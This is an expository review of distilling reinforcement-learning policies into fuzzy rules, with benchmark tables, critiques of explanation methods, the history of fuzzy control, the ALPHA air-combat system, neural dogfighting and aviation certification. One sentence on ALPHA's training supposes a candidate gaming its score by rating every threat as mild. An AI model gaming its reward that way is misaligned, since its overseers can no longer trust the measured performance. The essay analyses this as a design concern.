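In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) copied a policy for a version of the lunar lander with continuously adjustable thrust. Their teacher was a PPO network with two layers of 64 units, which earned returns above 200. They recorded 5,000 states and actions and used 80 per cent of them for training.

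K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the states into as many groups as there are to be rules. For each of the eight inputs, a triangular membership function peaks at the group's centre and reaches zero 1.5 spreads away on either side. Each conclusion is a linear formula with coefficients $p_i$ and a constant $t_i$. Ridge regression chooses them by minimising

$$\sum_j w_i(s_j)\,\big(a_j-p_i\cdot s_j-t_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert p_i\rVert^2$$

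where $a_j$ is the teacher's action in state $s_j$ and $w_i(s_j)$ is the rule's firing strength there. States that fit the rule well therefore count most, and the last term discourages large coefficients. Araballi and colleagues compared the result with a small neural network of 32 hidden units and an ordinary decision tree.

| Copy | Actions that match the teacher's | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
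| 4 fuzzy rules, triangular | 97.83% | 0.0007 |
| 8 fuzzy rules, triangular | 95.83% | 0.0012 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, triangular | 81.48% | 0.0053 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, Gaussian | 81.38% | 0.0037 |
| Decision tree with 16 leaves | 60.14% | 0.0074 |
| Small neural network | 96.84% | 0.0016 |

The 21-point lead of the 16 fuzzy rules over the tree looks larger than it is. The mean squared errors imply a typical error of about 0.073 for the rules and 0.086 for the tree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper does not define how close two thrusts must be to count as a match, and a different tolerance could widen or narrow the gap. Each leaf of the tree outputs two fixed thrusts, 32 numbers in all, while the conclusions of the 16 rules have 288 coefficients. In *ORCAID*'s pendulum tests, which involved no fuzzy blending, replacing linear formulas with constants reduced a small copy's return from 88 to 65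 per cent of the teacher's. Some of the rules' advantage over the tree probably comes from their formulas too.

Araballi and colleagues conclude from the four-rule result that the teacher's strategy consists of a few dominant modes, and that 16 rules break these up or fit noise. A few dominant modes are plausible, but the method may have caused the drop with 16 rules. K-means groups the states without using the actions, and the regression fits each rule separately even though the controller blends them. A single linear formula would have been a useful baseline, because if it also matched most of the teacher's actions, the four rules would add little.

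The printed rules also show that readable wording can be misread. One rule sets the side thrust to 0.71 when the lander is left of its target, which the paper describes as a strong push to the right. Another sets it to −1.74 when the lander is far to the left and high up. The paper also describes this as a push to the right, although the sign is opposite and the value is outside the permitted range. An engineer checking the rules for safety would need to know which interpretation is right.

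### Measuring how many rules share a decision

A decision is easier to explain if one rule dominates than if many rules contribute equally. Araballi and colleagues measure this with what they call fuzzy rule activation density, the sum of the squared normalised firing strengths:

$$\text{FRAD}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2$$

It equals 1 if a single rule fires and $1/N$ if all $N$ rules fire equally. In the pole example, the four active rules had strengths of 0.48, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.08, which gives

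$$0.48^2+0.12^2+0.32^2+0.08^2\approx 0.354$$

A value of 0.354 is equivalent to about 2.8 rules firing equally, since 1/0.354 is 2.8. The 16-rule copies of the lunar lander policy averaged 0.814 with triangular membership functions and 0.723 with Gaussian ones, which never reach zero. The paper's worked example wrongly gives 0.89 for a state in which two rules fire at 0.7 and 0.28; the formula gives 0.59.

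The measure can mislead designers who try to maximize it. An ordinary decision tree always scores 1, because exactly one leaf applies, so raising the score means losing the smooth blending that distinguishes fuzzy control. The score also doesn't reflect what the rules conclude. A lunar lander decision made by one rule still depends on two formulas with eight inputs each, whereas the four rules behind the pole's 2.6 N each contain one fixed force.

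### A close copy can still crash

Araballi and colleagues flew their copies alone, from ten starting states. They compared the flight paths with the teacher's using dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even if one runs slightly ahead of the other. The 16-rule copy had an average distance of 1.05, compared with 1.32 for the tree and 0.55 for the small network. The paper doesn't report the copies' returns or how many landed safely.

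These figures would matter because fidelity does not reliably predict return. *ORCAID* measured both for several kinds of copy, including rules from Cubist, a program whose rules also end in linear formulas. In the table, the error is the mean squared difference between the copy's actions and the teacher's on test data.

| Task | Copy | Error | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Cubist, 2 rules | 0.107 | −1% |
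| Lunar lander | decision tree, depth 20 | 0.102 | 39% |
| Lunar lander | Cubist, 20 rules | 0.068 | 63% |
| Lunar lander | *ORCAID*, depth 5 | 0.067 | 92% |
| Balancing one pole | Cubist, 1 rule | 0.017 | 101% |
| Balancing one pole | Cubist, 2 rules | 0.012 | 63% |
| Balancing two linked poles | Cubist, 100 rules | 0.012 | 51% |
| Balancing two linked poles | *ORCAID*, depth 3 | 0.012 | 103% |

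With two linked poles, two copies had the same error, but one had twice the return of the other. With one pole, the copy closer to the teacher did much worse. *ORCAID* attributes such cases to small deviations that add up and lead to a different course. The errors of Araballi's copies were more than ten times smaller than those of the lunar lander copies in the table, so they may well have landed. But the teachers and test states differed, and only testing the landings would show whether they did.

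Where an error occurs also matters. A thrust that is off by 0.1 does little harm high above the ground but may break a landing leg just before touchdown, yet the average error counts both equally. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) criticises most distillation methods for considering only how closely the copy's behaviour matches the original's. It proposes also using the value of each action, which reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate already.

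Conversely, a copy can earn a perfect return but behave quite differently from the original policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree copied a network that balanced a pole with smooth forces. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but did so by rapidly switching the force from one side to the other. On a real machine, this switching could wear out the motor, and the return did not measure that wear.

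### A fuzzy explanation of a controller that stays in charge

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) uses fuzzy rules only to explain a controller. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model classifies the question as being about one state, a region or the controller's overall behaviour. XCF samples states from that range, records the controller's actions and fits a TSK system to them. It uses the fitted system to calculate how much each input contributes to the action. The language model turns these figures and the rules into a written report.

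One experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how to make an explainer behave more like the controller it copies. The task was to balance a pole on a cart. For each of 50 starting states, they fitted explainers in several ways, let each one control the cart, and compared the pole's movement with its movement under the original controller.

| Explainer fitted to | Error in the force | Error in the pole's angle over time |
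|---|---|---|
| states from the whole range | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| states near the starting state | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| nearby states, then also the whole range | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| all of these, then the simulated movement | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Fitting the explainer only to nearby states cut the error in the force by a factor of 20 but made the movement slightly less accurate, because the pole soon left the region the explainer had learned. Adding states from the whole range made the force less accurate but the movement seven times more accurate. The test favoured the explainer because the controller it had to explain was also fuzzy.

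The harder test used a wheeled robot that avoids obstacles, controlled by a neural network trained with PPO. Yin and colleagues compared their method with LIME, which fits a linear model around a single decision, and with SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance a method assigns to each input and that input's approximate effect on the output. On four maps, the fuzzy method scored between 0.61 and 0.67, LIME between 0.45 and 0.52, and SHAP between 0.54 and 0.59. The fuzzy surrogate accounted for 74 to 80 per cent of the variation in the output, compared with 24 to 29 per cent for LIME's linear model.

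The fuzzy surrogate is clearly better than a linear one here, but it leaves at least a fifth of the variation unexplained. It also predicts only how hard the robot turns, so its rules cannot explain why the robot went left rather than right. The scores probably apply to larger rule bases than the ones a user sees. The paper's settings give 243 rules (five inputs with three terms each), but the explanations it prints use two or three inputs and eight or nine rules.

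In what they call simulated user experiments, which had no human participants, Yin and colleagues describe how an engineer might investigate a robot's sharp turn. The direction of the obstacle has an importance of 0.0740 and the direction of the target 0.0708, so the two matter almost equally. Yet the paper's sample language-model summary describes the robot as "primarily reacting to obstacle direction" and leaves out that the target mattered nearly as much. Yin and colleagues did test whether small language models recognise the scope of a question, and the models were right in 94.5 to 100 per cent of 1,000 generated queries, but this doesn't show whether the reports they write are accurate.

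### Can the explanation be wrong about the network?

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. If a copy agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user may not know which. Anyone looking for a fault then has to check both models.

Even if the copy always agreed with the network, it might not work in the same way. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest. The model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the model could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS used only those two. Similarly, the Mountain Car copy ignores the car's position, but the network may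 still use it.

Araballi and colleagues cite Rudin in support of their method, taking her criticism to apply to LIME and SHAP, whose explanations of single decisions may contradict one another. They instead offer one set of rules for the whole policy. This makes the explanations consistent, but Rudin's objection covers any separate model that imitates a black box, including theirs. They also argue that engineers could formally verify and certify a small rule base. That is a good reason to replace the network with the rules, but a proof about the rules would guarantee nothing about the network if it stayed in control.

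Yin and colleagues implicitly answer Rudin, whom they do not discuss, by refining the copy until it moves the system as the original does. This reduces the errors she worries about, but they check only the starting states they simulate. Two controllers can also produce the same movement for different reasons.

A better defence is to treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it on the network. *ORCAID* does this with a simulated swimmer that has a symmetrical body. It takes a rule from the copy, mirrors its conditions, and lets the mirrored rule override the network wherever the rule applies. If the return rises, the network has not fully learned the symmetry. The return rose in 61 per cent of the trials, by up to 4.2 per cent. The copy did not have to be accurate, because the test for a weakness was the change in the network's own return.

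Rudin's objection no longer applies if the copy replaces the network, but the return may then fall. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) give an example from the car industry, where they say regulations rule out neural policies for gearbox control. They trained a network to choose gears in a simulation, copied it into a small decision tree and converted the tree into a table with 30 entries. The network achieved 46.5 miles per gallon, the table 40.9 and an existing controller 38.8. The table kept only about a quarter of the network's improvement over the existing controller, though it followed the required speed more closely than either of them.

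The table also contained an obvious mistake. At higher road speeds, with the pedal pressed no more than halfway, it selected eighth gear at every engine speed except the highest, where it dropped to fifth. The network had stayed in eighth at that point in the simulated drive, so the copying probably introduced the error. Laflamme and colleagues point out that an engineer could change the entry to eighth and test the table again.

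## Fuzzy controllers in air-combat simulators, factories and trains

Fuzzy rules have controlled real machines since the 1970s, and in recent years neural policies have flown fighter jets and shaped the plasma in a fusion experiment. Both clearly work outside the laboratory. These deployments are weak evidence of which performs better, because companies that install one controller rarely test a rival on the same machine with the same sensors and equally careful tuning.

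### A steam engine, a kiln and a subway

The first fuzzy controller is an exception, because it was compared with a rival controller on the same machine. Assilian's *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems* describes the PhD project, in which a computer had to regulate the model steam engine by adjusting its heater and throttle. Assilian first measured how the engine responded, fitted a rough mathematical model and designed a conventional digital controller. He then tried learning controllers, some of them built on an early kind of artificial neuron, but they learned slowly and badly from a human teacher. Assilian concluded that the real obstacle was the lack of a common language between teacher and machine, and turned to fuzzy rules to provide one.

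The fuzzy controller achieved control "comparable" with the conventional one, so when Mamdani and Assilian wrote that their rules did far better than expected, they meant better than they had expected, not better than conventional control. Assilian also used the finished fuzzy controller to train the learning controllers, so training other controllers was one of the first uses of fuzzy control. This is the reverse of distilling a neural policy into rules.

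Cement kilns, which are long rotating furnaces, are hard to model, but experienced operators run them by rules of thumb. The first kiln under fuzzy control came on line in Denmark in 1976. Holmblad and Østergaard of the engineering company F.L. Smidth described the method in 1982 and reported results about as good as an operator's, with slightly lower fuel consumption. Such results would be expected because the program applies the operators' own rules without lapses from fatigue.

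When the subway line in Sendai, Japan, opened in 1987, a fuzzy system from Hitachi controlled how its trains accelerated, braked and stopped. Accounts usually credit the system with gentler rides, more accurate stops and about 10 per cent less energy use than conventional automatic control. However, it also contained a model that predicted the effect of each possible brake or power setting. It rated these predictions with fuzzy rules such as "if this setting will give an accurate stop and a comfortable ride, choose it". A conventional controller with the same predictions might have done as well.

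It is also hard to tell how much fuzzy rules improved many Japanese products of the period. A Mitsubishi air conditioner with 50 fuzzy rules heated and cooled five times faster than its predecessor and used 24 per cent less power. Some of the gain probably came from new hardware, since better rules alone are unlikely to increase the speed that much.

*Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* concluded from experience of this kind in 1990 that fuzzy controllers give better results than conventional ones, but noted that there was no systematic procedure for designing them. *Industrial applications of fuzzy logic at General Electric* claims that fuzzy control drastically reduced the time and cost of developing controllers for nonlinear systems, including aircraft engines and steam turbines. This claim is more plausible than a general advantage in performance, because an engineer who can describe a control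 strategy in words may not need to build a detailed model first.

### Did fuzzy logic deserve the credit?

The computer scientist Charles Elkan thought that it did not. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, a revision of a conference paper from the year before, starts with a logical objection. With the minimum as "and", fuzzy logic usually gives "A or B" the larger of the two degrees of truth and "not A" one minus the degree of A. In classical logic, the following two statements are equivalent, since both mean "if A, then B":

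$$\neg(A\land\neg B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\lor(\neg A\land\neg B)$$

Suppose A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4. Then "not (A and not B)" has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, while "B or (not A and not B)" has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6, although the two statements are equivalent in classical logic. Elkan proved that if equivalent statements must always have equal degrees, then B can only have the same degree as A or one minus that degree, which rules out a continuous scale of truth.

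In a reply printed with Elkan's article, the fuzzy-logic specialists George Klir and Bo Yuan argued that this requirement was never part of fuzzy logic, and that adding outside requirements makes any system narrower. Elkan thought the theorem harmless in existing controllers, because they do not reason in long chains and nobody transforms their rules by formal logic. It does matter when someone edits rules by hand, because replacing a complicated condition with a simpler one that means the same in ordinary logic can change how strongly the rule fires.

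Elkan's larger argument was that the fuzzy controllers then in use succeeded in practice because of four features. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. The rules led directly from sensor readings to actions, without intermediate conclusions, and recorded simple correlations rather than a theory of the machine. People or learning algorithms then tuned the controllers' numbers over many trials. In Elkan's view, these features together make it possible to find out which part of a controller to change when it performs badly. Any other method with a few rules and adjustable numbers could have had the same features.

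Hamid Berenji, a researcher at NASA, replied that fuzzy logic itself keeps the number of rules small, because each fuzzy term covers a wide range of measurements and the controller interpolates between rules. This is a good argument for fuzzy terms over sharp categories, but it does not show that fuzzy logic is necessary, because a radial basis function network interpolates in the same way.

Mamdani instead emphasised in his reply that editing a fuzzy rule changes the controller's behaviour only in the states where that rule applies, whereas changing a setting of a conventional controller affects its behaviour in every state. He also argued that successful products cannot prove or disprove a theory, because every application includes domain knowledge and practical fixes from outside the theory. This argument protects fuzzy logic from Elkan's criticism, but it also means that advocates cannot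 cite cameras and subways as evidence for fuzzy logic.

Abramovitch (1999), in *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate*, reports a public debate between Lotfi Zadeh and Michael Athans, a pioneer of optimal control. Athans argued that sophisticated conventional methods could beat fuzzy control on any well-understood problem. He said that copying a human operator makes sense only if the human is good at the job, and that control theory exists because people often aren't. According to Abramovitch, a sceptic about fuzzy control, Zadeh did not contest the claim about performance. Zadeh presented fuzzy control as an addition to conventional methods, for tasks such as parking a car that are hard to describe in equations.

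One panellist asked Athans whether fuzzy control at least gave people a transparent way to approach a problem. Athans said it might for simple problems, but he did not see how it could for large systems with many variables. Fuzzy trees are one answer to that objection, provided the quantities passed between their parts keep their meaning.

In a seminar talk from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, where Abramovitch worked, the speaker called for fuzzy and conventional controllers to be compared using the same sensors, actuators, computing power and sample rate (how often they read the sensors). The speaker had never seen such a comparison, and most of the work in this history does not meet that standard. The sample rate alone can decide the result, because almost any digital controller fails if it reads its sensors too rarely.

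### What factories use instead

Most factories settled on the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is simpler than either fuzzy rules or a neural network. It reacts to the error $e$ through three terms, each with one number to set:

$$u=K_p\,e+K_i\int e\,dt+K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* describes a survey by the automation company Honeywell of 11,600 regulatory controllers at 18 sites such as refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. Regulatory controllers hold a flow, temperature or pressure at its target. On average, 97.3 per cent of a site's controllers used PID and 1.7 per cent used some other feedback method. Any fuzzy or neural controllers in the survey must have been among that 1.7 per cent.

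The survey would have missed a fuzzy program that sets targets for PID controllers, which is a common way to supervise a plant, and it did not cover trains or consumer goods. More recent figures still suggest that PID dominates the lowest level of control. Shah (2019) reports that the oil company Saudi Aramco monitors about 15,000 PID loops and 50 applications of model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan ahead.

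Desborough and Miller give three reasons for PID's dominance: it works very well in most applications, it is easy to understand, and every industrial control system already includes it. Programming an alternative can take up to a hundred times as much effort. Readability therefore seems to matter to factories, but a formula with three numbers is easier to read than a rule base with dozens.

PID is popular but often does not perform well. In a larger sample of 26,000 PID controllers, only 32 per cent were acceptable or excellent. Another 36 per cent were in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time, although for some of these that was normal. Better algorithms, whether fuzzy or neural, would not fix many of the faults. At one plant, for example, a team looking for gas leaks tightened the seals on valves. Weeks later the valves were sticking and the controllers had become sluggish,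 so the control engineer had the seals loosened again.

### ALPHA: four aircraft against two

The best-known claim of high performance for fuzzy control is about ALPHA, the genetic fuzzy tree for air combat. Nick Ernest's company Psibernetix began developing it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015, as an opponent for pilots training in a simulator. All its fights take place beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other by radar and fire missiles.

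Ernest and Cohen describe a tree with separate branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness. In the defensiveness branch, the first fuzzy controller combines the distance to an enemy with the altitudes of both aircraft into an "effective range". A second combines that range with the enemy's direction and turning rate into a rating from 0 to 100 per cent. If the rating exceeds a threshold, the aircraft fires missiles to protect itself. The rating also determines which aircraft take evasive action when a missile's target is unknown.

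Where ALPHA's designers knew the best solution to part of the problem, they programmed it directly, and they also built in tactics from experienced fighter experts. The genetic algorithm tuned the rest by having candidates fight an older Air Force program and, later, fixed versions of ALPHA itself. The score penalised the defensiveness of ALPHA's aircraft throughout each fight, to reward winning without coming close to danger. This works only if training cannot alter the defensiveness rating, because otherwise a candidate could improve its score by rating every threat as mild.

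In the published mission, four ALPHA aircraft defend a coast against two attackers with equally agile aircraft.

| | ALPHA's side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 2 |
| Missiles per aircraft | 4 medium-range | 4 long-range and 4 short-range |
| Support from a radar aircraft | no | yes |
| Knowledge of the enemy at the start | limited, without the number of aircraft | not stated |

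The attackers can shoot from further away, so ALPHA has to manoeuvre them into a bad position. In one example, an ALPHA aircraft on the northern flank fires a missile that is unlikely to hit but forces the target to turn away. The aircraft on the southern flank then fires two more along the escape route. The firing computer had rated these two missiles as easy to evade because its calculation did not include the blocked route.

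Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, took manual control of the attackers in October 2015. He had taught air-combat tactics and had directed or flown in thousands of interceptions, many of them from the ground or a radar aircraft. He easily beat the older Air Force program but never scored a kill against ALPHA, which shot him down every time. He called ALPHA the "most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

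This is impressive, but Ernest and Cohen do not report how many times Lee fought. If he lost three independent fights out of three, his true chance of winning one could be as high as 63 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). If he lost ten out of ten, the limit would be 26 per cent. Lee was also not an independent judge, because he is a co-author of the paper and had helped to develop ALPHA's tactics after an early version suffered heavy losses. However, knowing those tactics should have helped him to beat ALPHA.

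ALPHA also had twice as many aircraft and reacted much faster. It could reassess the whole situation 154 times per second, while a person needs 0.15 to 0.30 seconds just to respond to something visible. Speed may explain part of the result, as with the StarCraft II controller. *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), a University of Cincinnati press release, states that ALPHA went on to beat other experts, even when its aircraft were handicapped in speed, turning, missiles and sensors, but it gives no names or scores.

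The tests show that a fuzzy tree trained on a $500 computer can handle a complicated task well enough to exhaust an experienced opponent. Measuring how much its readable rules reduce its performance would require a neural policy to fight in the same simulator, with the same aircraft and expert advice. ALPHA's only reported computer opponents were other versions of itself and the program that Lee could beat easily.

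### From ALPHA to a toolkit

The French defence and aerospace company Thales bought Psibernetix in 2018 according to its own later account, or in June 2019 according to the trade press. In its announcement, Thales said ALPHA had consistently defeated the world's top pilots, although the published paper names only Lee as an opponent. Defense Daily's *Thales Expands on Psibernetix AI for Smarter Fighter Pilot Training Software* (2019) reports that Thales was redesigning the algorithms for software that trains fighter pilots.

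Thales then turned to selling the method. Its *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Toolkit that makes AI simple for critical decision-making* (2022) presents tools for building such systems, and its *AI toolkit for civil and military critical decisions* advertises licences for discovery, development and deployment. The company lists aerospace, banking, medicine and cars as possible uses, but names no product or aircraft that runs on a fuzzy tree. It also says the method performs as well as other AI methods, but there seems to be no published trial of ALPHA or its successors against a well-trained neural policy.

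The method was still attracting investment in 2026. The University of Cincinnati's *UC celebrates partnership with Thales* (2026) reports that Thales opened a shared workspace in April with the university, where Ernest had invented genetic fuzzy trees. NAFIPS (2026), the North American society for fuzzy research, called this one of the most prominent industrial deployments of fuzzy AI in safety-critical aerospace. The society has an interest in saying so, since Thales sponsors its conference and Ernest is its president-elect. The announcement describes a research partnership and identifies no system in service.

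### Neural policies in dogfights

The best-known air-combat results for neural policies come from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, eight teams entered programs for simulated close-range, guns-only duels between two F-16 fighters. A policy trained by the company Heron Systems with deep reinforcement learning won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

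By the same calculation as for Lee, that score of five losses out of five is compatible with the loser having a 45 per cent chance of winning each duel. The simulator also gave the policy the opponent's exact position, which real sensors could not do. The policy relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because they risk a collision.

DARPA then moved to real aircraft. From December 2022, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 they flew it in close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won.

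| | ALPHA, 2015 | DARPA's final, 2020 | X-62A, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | fuzzy tree with built-in expert tactics | neural policy | machine-learning agents |
| Setting | simulator | simulator | real aircraft |
| Distance | beyond visual range | close range | close range |
| Aircraft | four against two | one against one | one against one |
| Result | Lee lost every fight, number unknown | 5–0 against one pilot | not published |

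These records don't show which kind of controller is better, because the tasks differed and a controller that excels at one might fail at the other. A close-range duel mainly tests flying, because small differences in angle and speed decide who gets to shoot. ALPHA's task was mainly coordination, with uncertain information and few missiles.

A 2025 flight test came closer to ALPHA's task. The Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, including one against a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, so a learned controller without readable rules has now worked at this range in a real aircraft, whereas ALPHA's published results all come from a simulator. The companies did not release results that would allow a comparison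 of the two controllers' skill.

### Plasma, racing drones and a distillation column

Neural policies have also controlled machines that require very fast decisions. A tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and engineers usually design separate PID controllers for the plasma's position and current, with further controllers for its shape. Degrave and colleagues, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), replaced this design with one neural network on a tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second. Trained entirely in a simulator, it produced several plasma shapes on the real machine, including two separate plasmas at once.

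For a new shape, the researchers changed the reward and retrained instead of redesigning several controllers by hand. General Electric's engineers reported a similar saving in design effort with fuzzy control, though they described the strategy rather than the goal. A full grid of fuzzy rules would need far too many rules for this task, which involves dozens of measurements, and nobody seems to have tried a fuzzy tree on it.

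*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes a neural policy that flew a drone using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. The policy won 15 of 25 races against three human champions under close to equal conditions. However, it had trained for one track and one kind of lighting, and it could not recover from a crash as the human pilots could.

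Factories have also used reinforcement learning, though not always with neural networks. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used a learned controller to run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had worked the valves by hand because PID control had not worked on the column. The controller uses kernels, functions that compare the present state with earlier ones, so it is neither a rule base nor a deep network. JSR later adopted it for regular use.

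### What certifying bodies ask for

Aviation authorities have not made readability a condition for approving AI in aircraft, though supporters of fuzzy trees often present it as the way to get approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024 and began turning it into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, developers should take several steps that do not require a model people can read: define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data cover them, test the trained model on separate data, and check in use that the inputs stay within those conditions.

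EASA asks for explanations, but the kind of explanation depends on who needs it. A pilot may need to know the reason for a piece of advice in time to act on it, while an accident investigator needs recorded data. Either a readable model or an added explanation can serve these purposes, if accurate enough. If a controller makes hundreds of small corrections per second, a pilot would have no use for an explanation of each one.

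The 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves reinforcement learning to later work, so it offers no complete route to approval for a neural policy that flies an airliner by itself. A genetic fuzzy tree would face the same difficulty even though it is readable, because it also learns by trial in a simulator and its designers would have to show that the simulator was realistic.

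In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration mainly distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use. A frozen neural network and a frozen rule base both belong to the first group, and engineers can test either one as a fixed piece of software.

Runtime limits offer another way to use a controller that nobody can read. A simple monitor checks the state of the aircraft and hands control to a trusted backup if the state leaves a safe set $S$:

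$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if the state is in } S\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The safe set must leave the backup enough room to recover. Suppose a backup controller can rescue a pole that leans up to 8 degrees, and the pole can tilt by at most 2 degrees between two checks. The monitor must then intervene at 6 degrees, even if the learned controller could have handled 7. The standards organisation ASTM covers this approach for aircraft in its standard practice F3269. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but do not have to understand the learned controller. A small fuzzy controller could serve as the backup, where its readability would be useful and its lower performance would rarely matter.

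A monitor can prevent only the failures its designers specified. It can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude, but it cannot detect that a policy is using a poor tactic or wasting fuel within permitted limits. Readable rules could help because a person reading them can sometimes spot a bad decision before it causes measurable harm.

Fuzzy controllers also fit older software standards better than neural policies do. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, developers are expected to trace code back to written requirements. A rule such as "if the shot would injure a friendly unit, hold fire" can have its own requirement, whereas a single weight in a neural network cannot. The advantage shrinks once a genetic algorithm has chosen the rules and adjusted the membership functions, because the developer then has to justify numbers that no person selected.
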